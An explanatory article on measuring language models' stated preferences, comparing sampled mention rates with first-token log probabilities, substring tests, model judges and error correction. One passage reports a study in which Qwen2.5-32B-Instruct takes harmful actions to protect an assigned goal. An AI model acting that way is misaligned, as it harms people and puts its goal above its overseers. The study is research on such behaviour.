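# Sampled Mention Rates and First-Token Log Probabilities as Measures of a Language Model's Stated Preference

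## What do the two measures estimate?

A language model's stated preference is what the model says it prefers when asked. Researchers have asked models about numbers, brands, airports and moral values, and they commonly measure how strongly a model favours a particular word, the target string, in one of two ways. They can ask the same question many times and calculate the share of replies that contain the target, called the mention rate. Or they can run the model on the question once, without generating a reply, and read off the probability that a reply would begin with the target, usually as a logarithm. For the same model and question, the two figures can differ several-fold without either being wrong, because they are probabilities of different events.

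The word "stated" comes from economics and marketing, where researchers have long separated what people say they prefer from what they then choose (*Alignment Revisited*, 2025). Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Revealed Preferences* that most work on AI preferences studies stated preferences, where the model says what it would prefer and faces no consequences. In their own experiments, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to do that task, which they count as a revealed preference. A model asked for its favourite instrument doesn't have to act on its answer, so the answer is a stated preference. Stated preferences also depend on which answers the question permits. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when asked to choose between two values, and the share of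 these neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. In slightly different letters from those of Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, it is

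$$P(x \mid c) = \frac{\exp(z_x/T)}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_v/T)}$$

where $c$ is the context (the prompt plus whatever the model has written already), $z_x$ is the logit of token $x$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the model's own probabilities stand; below 1 the likeliest tokens gain at the expense of the rest.

Generation is a loop. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the context, runs the model again, and carries on until it draws a special end-of-reply token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of one-step probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

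$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. It is 0 for a probability of 1, −0.69 for 0.5, and −4.61 for 0.01. Logarithms turn long products into sums and keep tiny numbers readable, but they add no information.

At each step of generation, the model computes a probability distribution over tens of thousands of tokens, and one token is drawn from it. Sampling records only the drawn tokens, across many replies, while the log-probability method records the distribution itself, but only for the first token of the reply.

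### Two recipes

To measure a mention rate:

1. Fix the prompt, the temperature and the maximum length.
2. Draw $n$ replies, each in a fresh conversation.
3. Check each reply for the target with a substring test, which looks for a given sequence of characters anywhere in the text.
4. Divide the number of hits by $n$.

Written out, with $s$ for the target string, $y_i$ for the $i$-th reply and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

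$$\hat{M} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s \in y_i]$$

*Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) uses this formula for brand names but averages over a set of different queries, so its figure mixes variation between questions with variation between draws. Repeated draws from a single prompt isolate the variation between draws, which is the quantity to compare with a log probability.

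In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) applied a similar recipe to 105 models, using 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." He ran each prompt in eight fresh conversations at a requested temperature of 1.0. Oak made up 95% of the tree answers. Single-word replies let Parikh match whole answers exactly, but the results also depend on the prompt's wording. Removing the one-word instruction barely changed oak's lead, but it changed the most common painter from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh.

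Longer replies need a rule for what counts as a mention. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) counts negative remarks about a brand as well as recommendations, and also counts names inside web addresses. A careless test also counts accidental matches, as when the first version of *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) found the firm EY inside the word "they".

To read a first-token probability:

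1. Format the prompt exactly as the model receives it in use, up to the point where its reply would begin.
2. Run the model once and take the logits at the last position.
3. Apply the softmax over the full vocabulary at $T = 1$.
4. Look up the target's token and take the logarithm.

*JET* (2026) specifies that the denominator for this scoring includes every token in the vocabulary, and that the method uses no sampling, temperature rescaling or removal of unlikely tokens. Repeated runs give the same result, apart from small numerical differences, because nothing is drawn at random.

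Anyone can inspect the logits of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, but companies that sell access to closed models show much less. Buchanan and Foster therefore read logits from the open models in their study and repeatedly sampled choices from the closed ones. When a company does expose log probabilities, it often gives them only for the most likely tokens. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, received the top five, and *MORABLES* (2025) reports twenty for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the target token isn't on the list, only an upper bound on its probability is known. Gu and colleagues treated missing tokens as having zero probability, which was reasonable in their case because the top five probabilities already summed to nearly one.

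Many studies start the model's reply with an answer prefix, fixed text after which the next token has to be the answer. They read that token rather than the first token of a free reply. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) tested whether a model believed that an invented drug was real. It gave the model the text "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the continuation, rescaled to sum to one. The arithmetic is the same as in the four steps above, but the context is different, so the result is the probability of a different event.

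### The definitions

Let $Y$ be the reply to a fixed prompt at a fixed temperature, let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be its tokens, and let $s$ be the target string. The mention rate that sampling estimates is

$$M(s) = P(s \text{ occurs anywhere in } Y)$$

The first-token probability of a token $t$ is

$$F(t) = P(X_1 = t)$$

If the model's vocabulary has no single token for the target, so that $s$ is a run of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, a researcher can compute its full-string probability at the opening position:

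$$S(s) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(X_j = t_j \mid X_1 = t_1, \dots, X_{j-1} = t_{j-1})$$

Some papers, such as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), also multiply the product by the probability that the reply then ends, in order to compare short and long candidates as complete replies. This narrows the event further, because the reply must consist only of the target.

A reply that opens with the target also contains it, so $S(s)$ cannot exceed $M(s)$. $F(t)$ cannot exceed $M(s)$ either if the single token $t$ is the whole target. If $t$ is only the target's first piece, $F(t)$ can exceed $M(s)$, because a reply that begins with "C" may continue as "Clarinet" instead.

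Huang and Liu (2026) measure a narrowly defined event in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. They define preference as the way a model spreads probability over equally valid answers, and they test it by asking for a number between 1 and 30. For each candidate, they compute the probability that its digits come next after a given lead-in, followed by something other than a digit, then divide by the total for all thirty candidates. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.79 on the number 17 after its own lead-in. Huang and Liu warn that these scores are not frequencies of unrestricted replies, and they report them separately from counts of generated answers because the two event definitions are "not interchangeable".

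### What links them

One identity connects the first token to the mention rate. Every reply begins with exactly one token, so the replies that mention the target can be sorted by how they open:

$$M(s) = \sum_{x} P(X_1 = x) \; P(s \text{ occurs in } Y \mid X_1 = x)$$

We can calculate the probability that a reply mentions the target by multiplying the probability of each possible opening by the chance that a reply with that opening mentions the target somewhere, then adding up the products.

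Suppose someone asks a model for its favourite musical instrument, and the target string is "cello" in upper or lower case. For simplicity, suppose also that "Cello" is a single token.

| Opening token | Probability of the opening | Chance of a mention given the opening | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| My | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| The | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Cello | 0.04 | 1 | 0.040 |
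| Piano | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| other | 0.01 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.276 |

The mention rate is 27.6%, while the first-token probability of "Cello" is 4%, a log probability of −3.22. Both describe the same model at the same prompt and temperature, and neither has any sampling error. The 4% is one term in the sum that gives the mention rate. Another 22 percentage points come from replies that open with "I" or "My", such as "My favourite would have to be the cello" or "I don't play anything, but I am drawn to the cello".

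The mention rate can change while the first-token probability stays the same. If the chance of a mention after "I" rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the cello's mention rate rises to 45.6%, but its first-token probability stays at 4%. The two measures can also rank instruments differently. The piano leads the cello by 5% to 4% on first-token probability. But if the piano is mentioned in one in ten replies that open with "I", "My" or "The", and in one in fifty that open with "Cello", its mention rate is about 14%, roughly half the cello's original rate.

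The example probably makes the first token look more informative than it would be for a current model. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Gemma4-31B-it, an instruction-tuned model, puts nearly all its probability on a single opening token when it answers questions with checkable solutions. If "I" had a probability of 0.99 in the cello example, "Cello" could have at most 0.01, whatever the model went on to name. The mention rate would then be within one percentage point of the chance of a mention in answers that begin with "I".

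When both measures estimate the probability of the same event, they agree well. Gu and colleagues told eight models to write lists of digits following a stated distribution, then compared the token probabilities, averaged over the positions in the list, with each digit's share of the finished list. The average gap per digit was at most about 0.04 for every model. *MORABLES*, a multiple-choice test on the morals of fables, scored two models both by the option letter they generated and by the letter with the highest log probability, and the accuracies were statistically indistinguishable. In both studies, the scored token was the answer itself. So general unreliability in sampling or log probabilities does not explain the gap in the cello example.

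The digit lists give another reason to be cautious about reading a single position. In what Gu and colleagues call D-models, which include Qwen-2.5, one digit typically had a probability above 0.9 at each step, even when the instructions called for a nearly even spread. That digit changed from step to step, and the finished list roughly matched the requested spread. A log probability read at any one of those steps would have suggested that the model almost always chose the same digit.

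Asking the model to write down its own probabilities produces another quantity. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times at temperature 1.0 to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. It named Chicago O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway the other 3%. When they asked it to write out a probability for each airport instead, it spread the probability over 34 destinations. Those written percentages are themselves generated text, and they need not match the probabilities with which the model generates text.

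### Why nobody computes the mention rate exactly

Using the identity still requires sampling. The logits give the opening probabilities but not the values in the other column. The 0.20 beside "I" averages over every reply that could follow "I", weighted by its probability, and there are far too many replies to enumerate.

*Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) covers any model that predicts a sequence one event at a time, whether the events are words, purchases or app launches. It sorts questions about the sequence's future into five types. For each type, it gives the order of magnitude of the number of next-token distributions that an exact answer requires, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a horizon of $K$ steps.

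| Question | In the cello example | Cost of an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| What comes next? | Is the first token "Cello"? | $1$ |
| What comes $K$ steps from now? | Is the tenth token "cello"? | $V^{K-1}$ |
| When does $a$ next occur? | Does "cello" first appear at the tenth token? | $(V-1)^{K-1}$ |
| Does $a$ occur before $b$? | Does "cello" appear before "piano"? | $(V-2)^{K}$, for a lower bound |
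| How often does $a$ occur in $K$ steps? | Does "cello" appear exactly $n$ times? | $\binom{K}{n}(V-1)^{K-n}$ |

The third row defines a hitting time, written $\tau(a)$: the position at which $a$ first turns up. Both measures fit into this notation. The first-token probability is $P(\tau(a) = 1)$, the one entry in the table that costs a single run of the model. The mention rate within the first $K$ tokens adds up all the hitting times to that point:

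$$P(\tau(a) \le K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\tau(a) = k)$$

Real replies also stop, as in the fourth row. A reply with no length limit mentions the cello exactly when "cello" comes before the end-of-reply token, so the mention rate is $P(\tau(\text{cello}) < \tau(\text{end}))$.

Each of these probabilities is a sum over sequences. Boyd and colleagues illustrate it with a vocabulary of three symbols, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the event that $a$ first appears at the third step. Four sequences qualify: $bba$, $bca$, $cba$ and $cca$. The probability of each is a product of the model's next-symbol probabilities. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the same event involves about 2.5 billion sequences. For the twentieth step, which is well within an ordinary two-sentence reply, the number of sequences has 90 digits. Boyd and colleagues computed exact values only up to $K = 4$ in their main experiments, where the vocabularies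 had between 29 and 98 symbols.

Simpler models avoid this problem. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, so all paths that arrive at the same symbol can share the rest of the calculation, which then takes about $KV^2$ operations. But a language model's next-token distribution depends on the entire text so far, so two openings that differ by one word may lead to different continuations and can't share the calculation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to the cello question. Computing the probability that a sequence of $T$ tokens ends in the word "love" also requires a sum over roughly $V^T$ sequences.

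A better algorithm is unlikely to make the exact probability of a mention practical to compute in general. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove that even the probability of a reply having a given length is #P-hard to compute, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. They construct a model whose first $m$ tokens are random bits that assign true or false to the $m$ variables of a formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends its reply immediately; otherwise it writes one more token. The probability of the shorter reply is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^m$, so computing it would also give the number of solutions. The same argument applies to the probability of mentioning "cello" if the model writes that word before stopping only when the assignment satisfies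 the formula.

This is a worst-case result, and some cases are easy. If the prompt confines the reply to one token, the mention rate and the first-token probability are equal, and a single run gives both. Pachet and Roy also point out that fixing the beginning of a text is easy because the model continues from there, so using an answer prefix takes little extra computation. For free replies, adding up only the most likely paths gives a lower bound on the mention rate, but the bound may be poor. In a small test with GPT-2, a search of this kind at $K = 4$ had a median relative error of 82%.

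Sampling estimates $M(s)$ without computing the sum. If each complete reply is drawn with the probability the model gives it, the fraction of replies that contain the target is an unbiased estimate of $M(s)$, regardless of reply length or vocabulary size. The estimate has random error, which Boyd and colleagues reduce with importance sampling, drawing only from sequences that satisfy the query and reweighting them.

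## What does a substring test count, and what does it miss?

The mention rate measures exactly how often replies contain the characters "cello". A researcher who asks a model for its favourite instrument usually wants to know how often the model names the cello as its favourite. The substring test counts some replies that don't do this and misses some that do. The table compares it with a stricter test that accepts "cello" only as a separate word. Both tests are case-insensitive.

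| Reply | Is the cello the favourite? | Substring test | Whole-word test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cello, for its warmth." | yes | hit | hit |
| "I don't care for the cello." | no | hit | hit |
| A list of ten instruments, cello included | no | hit | hit |
| "You mentioned the cello, but I'd pick the oboe." | no | hit | hit |
| "The viola, with a glass of limoncello." | no | hit | miss |
| "The violoncello." | yes | hit | miss |
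| "Cellos, every time." | yes | hit | miss |
| "I'd love to be a cellist." | yes | miss | miss |
| "The chello." | yes | miss | miss |
| "Le violoncelle." | yes | miss | miss |

A whole-word test for "cello" excludes "limoncello", but it also misses "violoncello" and "cellos". A list of accepted surface forms catches most of these missed mentions. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, for instance, uses 77 aliases for 50 brands. Misspellings are harder to list in advance, and every added alias can produce new accidental matches.

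No spelling rule can exclude replies that negate the word, list it or repeat it, because the word does appear in them. Such replies can outnumber endorsements. In *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), a small language model classified most brand mentions in AI answers as neutral and fewer than one in ten as recommendations.

A substring test also counts names that a reply merely repeats from the prompt. If the question is "Do you prefer the cello or the piano?", a reply that restates it scores a hit for both instruments. The first version of *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* described its 250 queries as free of brand names, but 55 of them named a brand in the sample. The revised version also reports each result for only the 200 queries outside the block of brand comparisons.

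### How matching rules and reply formats change the count

Case folding, which treats "Cello" and "cello" as the same string, matters most at the start of a reply. In the worked example above, 4% of replies open with "Cello", so a search for the lower-case word alone could lose up to 4 points of the 27.6% mention rate. For brand names, case folding can add false matches. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) searched AI recommendations for Turkish suppliers and counted one called Kolay in four of six answers. All four matches were the Turkish adjective "kolay", meaning "easy", and case-sensitive matching cut the count to zero.

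Requiring word boundaries prevents matches inside longer words, such as "kia" in "nokia" and "uber" in "tuberculosis", both of which occurred in *From Prompt to Purchase*. Dropping the affected names changed that paper's result modestly, raising the estimated effect of a mention on brand recall from 2.08 to 2.49 percentage points. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* also standardises characters that have more than one computer encoding before it compares whole words, because two strings that look identical on screen may otherwise fail to match.

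A limit on reply length can only lower the mention rate for a given prompt, since it removes text. It cuts off genuine answers from models that begin with a disclaimer such as "I don't have personal tastes, but if I had to choose", which takes up a dozen tokens before any instrument appears. A generous limit leaves room for the answer but also for asides about other instruments. Empty replies also need a rule. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* excludes 136 empty answers from the denominator as missing data; counting them as failures to mention a brand would have lowered every rate.

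Telling the model to "answer in one word" prevents most negations, lists and repetitions. The evidence that format matters this much comes from multiple-choice tests. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pattern-matching rule's agreement score with human labels fell from 97.9 to 90.7 out of 100 when the prompt no longer constrained the answer's format. But the instruction can also change which answer the model gives, as it did for Parikh's painters, so counts taken with and without it measure answers to different questions.

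### Model judges

A substring test for "cello" can't distinguish "I love the cello" from "I don't care for the cello". Human readers can, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often instruct a second language model, called a model judge, to classify each reply.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between string search and a language-model classifier in *My Answer is C*, a paper about whether first-token probabilities match written answers. They hand-labelled 2,070 replies that five chat models gave to opinion-survey questions, and held back a fifth for testing. String search classified 55% of the test replies correctly. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, classified 35% correctly without examples and 72% with four examples. After fine-tuning on the labelled replies, it reached 99%.

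That 55% doesn't apply to a search for "cello", because the string search looked for an option letter followed by a full stop. Its accuracy ranged from 25% on Llama2-7b's replies to 72% on Llama2-13b's. Llama2-7b often refused in prose, so there was no option letter to find. The classifier's 99% may not hold for other models, because it was trained on replies from the same five models.

More recent comparisons mostly favour judges, by varying margins. In Molfese and colleagues' study, a pattern-matching rule scored 92.5 for overall agreement, against 95.3 for a model trained to extract answers and 98.5 for people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For the worst catalogue, the judge's error in the overall rate was 7.5 percentage points, against 28 to 53 points for five alternative methods. But a simple rule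 that compared sets of words beat the judge on one catalogue, Yelp's.

Judges make mistakes that string matching can't. In *CLEV* (2025), a judge rejected the correct answer that Hermann Müller was the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles, wrongly claiming that he had been chancellor instead. Exact string matching produced only 11 false positives in the same study, though it missed many correct answers that were worded differently. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues found that some judges marked the reply "Sure" as a correct answer to trivia questions, and that many occasionally rejected an answer copied word for word from the answer key. Those judges are now old, but *MemLens* (2026) still had to correct a newer judge, which agreed with a human consensus on 93.6% of 484 items, for leniency towards answers of one to three words. For a one-word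 reply such as "Cello", string matching is probably the safer choice.

### Correcting the observed rate

Suppose a person reads 1,000 replies to the instrument question and compares their judgment of each reply with the substring test's result. The counts below are invented, but they keep the 27.6% mention rate from the worked example.

| | Cello is the favourite | Cello isn't the favourite | Total |
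|---|---|---|---|
| "cello" found | 180 | 96 | 276 |
| "cello" not found | 20 | 704 | 724 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The cello is the favourite in 20% of replies, but the test counts 27.6%. The test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it counts, is 180/200 = 0.90. Its specificity, the share of other replies it leaves out, is 704/800 = 0.88.

The test and the reader agree on 88.4% of replies, but that figure doesn't show whether the test overcounts or undercounts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports almost the same agreement, 88.3%, between a model judge and human raters of legal answers. In that case the judge was too strict, accepting 62.1% of answers while the humans accepted 72.0%.

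If $\theta$ is the true share, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the expected observed rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

With the numbers above, a model that never chose the cello would still show a rate of 12%, and one that always chose it would show 90%. The test overstates the true share whenever that share is below about 55% and understates it above that point. Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

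$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here it gives $(0.276 + 0.88 - 1)/0.78 = 0.20$, the true share.

In practice, the researcher labels a random sample of the replies by hand, estimates $q_1$ and $q_0$ from it, and puts those estimates into the formula. The sample has to include misses as well as hits, since the false negatives are among the misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) adds that a sample chosen for convenience can give the wrong error rates if hard cases are more common in the full data than in the sample.

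Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that allows for error in both the main sample and the hand labels. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of that share.

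Correcting the substring count can give a less precise estimate than using the hand labels alone. With 1,000 replies and a separate random sample of 200 hand-labelled ones, the corrected interval for the cello would extend about 7 percentage points either side of 20%. Counting favourites among the 200 labelled replies alone would give about 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone gave the less variable estimate with seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots. Correction is worthwhile when the test is very accurate, or when one set of labels can be used for many prompts or models.

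Too few labelled examples can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one catalogue from only three examples, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. Low sensitivity can also make the correction fail. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught about a fifth of known problems in an AI agent's conversations, and on one dataset it flagged none. When the observed rate is zero, the corrected rate can't be above zero, so the formula couldn't account for the missed problems. An English-only search run on replies in several languages could fail in the same way.

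### When errors cancel between two models

Many studies care only about a difference, such as whether fine-tuning made a model fonder of the cello. If the test has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, then

$$p_A - p_B = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

Subtracting one observed rate from another cancels the background of false positives, but the result is smaller than the true difference. If the true share rises from 20% to 30%, the observed rate rises from 27.6% to 35.4%, a gap of 7.8 points instead of 10. The direction is still right, and models with the same error rates are still ranked correctly. Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. A case-insensitive substring test agreed only moderately with people about individual trivia answers (64 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 100), but its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.99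 with the human ranking.

The cancellation fails when one model's replies are harder to classify. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the cello's true share at 20% but makes the model more verbose, so it lists instruments more often and specificity falls from 0.88 to 0.70. The observed rate rises from 27.6% to 42%, which looks like a new preference. *MemLens* warns that substring matching favours verbose models and gives credit for strings that merely appear in their reasoning.

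*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case from real data in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. A study that compares models therefore needs hand labels for each model's answers, if only to check that the error rates are similar.

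### Option A, option B or neither

A single rate also doesn't show what the other replies contained. Suppose the question is whether the model prefers the cello or the piano, and a reader sorts each reply into "cello", "piano" or "neither". "Neither" covers refusals, claims to like both equally, and off-topic replies.

| | Cello | Piano | Neither | Cello's share of actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
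| Model 1 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 83% |

Both models choose the cello in 10% of replies, but Model 1 clearly favours the piano. Model 2 usually picks the cello when it makes a choice (83%), but it makes one in only 12 of every 100 replies.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, use this three-way split. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal that it could keep only by doing something harmful, and a model judge labelled each response as harmful, as a refusal or as neither. The rate of harmful action is then a product:

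$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{harmful or refusal}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{harmful or refusal})$$

When the model worked as an agent in a simulated environment, using tools over several steps, the harmful-action rate was low mainly because many runs never reached either outcome. Readers who saw only the rate could easily have concluded that the model refused. Jaipersaud and Creager also measured the model's preference from the probabilities of two answer tokens, rescaled to sum to one. This method has no "neither" category, so it assigns a definite preference even to a model that would seldom choose either answer in free text.

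Judges can mislabel "neither" replies in both directions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a judge and a human disagreed on 16 of 100 responses, and in 10 of those only the judge labelled the response a refusal to answer. Molfese and colleagues tested an answer-extraction model on responses that gave several answers. It flagged only 10.9% of them as invalid and assigned the rest to a single option. The first kind of error would inflate the "neither" count and the second would shrink it, so the hand-labelled sample needs enough "neither" replies to measure the error in that category too.

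## Why can the first token disagree with the answer?

The first-token probability of an answer is informative only if the model tends to begin its reply with the answer. This mattered less for early models. As Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Look at the Text*, GPT-3 and similar models followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret, and ranking the probabilities of the listed options was the practical alternative. Models trained to follow instructions write readable replies, but often start them with something other than the answer.

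Wang and colleagues measured the resulting disagreement in *My Answer is C*. They asked six older models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions about public issues, each with its options in ten different orders. They compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply, as labelled by their trained classifier. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and in 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Sampling noise can't explain the disagreement, because the software always chose the most likely token when generating replies.

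The two methods also disagree on questions that have right answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, they disagreed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B. Its accuracy was 41.0% when measured by the written answer and 34.9% when measured by the first token. For Llama 2 70B, they disagreed on 13.2% of questions, and the accuracies were closer, at 55.6% and 53.9%.

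### Replies that open with something else

One prompt in *My Answer is C* asked for only a single letter, but a model replied "Sure! Based on the information provided in the question, I would answer" before naming option C. First-token scoring still returns an answer because it ranks the letters by how likely each one is to open the reply, even if "Sure" is far more likely than any of them.

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) use "misalignment" for cases where the likeliest first token isn't a valid option letter, and "misinterpretation" for cases where the reply opens with an option letter that isn't its answer. For example, the reply "A possible answer could be C" counts towards option A. On MMLU, the likeliest first token was a valid option letter for 85.9% of questions with Qwen-2-7B,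 but for only 9.5% with Llama-3.1-8B.

Some models use the same opening nearly every time, so a researcher can skip it. In *Look at the Text*, Llama 2 always began with a space token, and Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:". Wang and colleagues also read the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the token-based answers slightly more stable when the wording of the question changed, but still less stable than the written answers. Reasoning models delay the answer further because they write out their reasoning first.

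A model's very strong preference for one first token may reveal little about the answer that follows. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* reports that on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, Gemma4-31B-it gives its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. The researchers then forced the model to begin with less likely tokens and let it finish each reply as usual. It solved 96.66% of the problems when it began with its most likely token and 96.63% when it began with its twentieth most likely, which had an average probability of about 3 in 10 million.

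The base version of the same model, before instruction tuning, spread its probability more widely, and its openers had a larger effect. Correctness fell from 70.01% with the most likely opener to 55.30% with the twentieth most likely. Openers may also matter more for a question about favourite instruments than for a maths problem, where many approaches lead to the same correct answer. The paper found that different openers led to continuations with different meanings, even with the openers removed from the compared text. If "I" and "The" lead to different instruments, forcing the model to start with one of them would change the mention rate.

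### Refusals and copied examples

When a model refuses to answer, it seldom does so with an option letter. Wang and colleagues listed "Refused" among the options in *My Answer is C*, but models often declined in prose instead, with replies such as "I don't have personal opinions". Llama 2 7B had the highest refusal rate, 51.4%, while Llama 2 70B refused less than 10% of the time. Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch between the first token and the written answer, but a considerable share remained when refusals were excluded.

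Models sometimes refuse benchmark questions as well as opinion questions. Wang and colleagues found in *Look at the Text* that Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral-scenarios category. First-token scoring still picked a letter for each one. It would likewise assign a favourite instrument to a model that always declines to name one.

An example in the prompt can change the first token too. One of the four instructions in *My Answer is C* included a dummy question with the placeholder options "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C". With this example, Llama 2 70B gave C the highest first-token probability in about 85% of cases, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, so C stood for different opinions on different runs. The model was evidently copying the letter from the example,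 though its written answers were spread more evenly.

When Wang and colleagues changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", the written answers shifted towards A and B, as did the first-token choices. They advise against such examples for questions about opinions or tastes, which, unlike factual questions, have no correct answer for an example to show.

### Renormalising over a small total

Researchers who read only the option tokens usually divide each probability by the sum for all the options, so that the results add up to 100%. If $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$, the renormalised value is

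$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The denominator is the option mass, the total probability that the next token is one of the options at all. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses it to measure how completely a model complied with the requested format. Renormalised values alone don't show it, as two invented models illustrate:

| | Cello | Piano | All other tokens | Option mass | Cello, renormalised | Piano, renormalised |
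|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 67% | 33% |
| Model 2 | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.040 | 0.960 | 67% | 33% |

With two options, the renormalised value depends only on the difference between their logits, because every other token cancels out of the formula. Model 2 usually opens with an instrument and picks the cello twice as often as the piano. Model 1 opens with an instrument in 3 replies out of 1,000, so its renormalised value of 67% for the cello describes the other 997 only if the cello-to-piano ratio is the same in those replies.

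Small first-token probabilities are also more easily distorted by replies that begin with an option's label but don't choose that option. Suppose the options are labelled A and B, and the model begins 2 in 1,000 replies with "A". Some of those may be sentences like "A difficult choice!", where "A" is just an article. Two such sentences per 1,000 replies would hardly matter if the model answered with a letter 96% of the time, but here they could account for the whole apparent preference for A.

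Dividing by the answer tokens' total probability can also make a model appear to give a moderate answer when it was unlikely to give any. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) asks models for a rating from 1 to 6, renormalises the probabilities of the six digits, and takes the probability-weighted average as the model's rating. If the digits had equal probabilities totalling only 0.003, this average would still be 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. The paper therefore also defines a "digit mass", which measures how much of the model's predicted probability is on a rating.

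With closed models, an option may be missing from the short list of tokens that the company returns. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the top 20 tokens and keeps the valid option letters. It gives the missing letters a provisional value based on the probability not covered by the list, and then renormalises. If no usable option probability is available, it assigns every option the same probability, so a model that never answers with a letter would appear to have no preference among the options.

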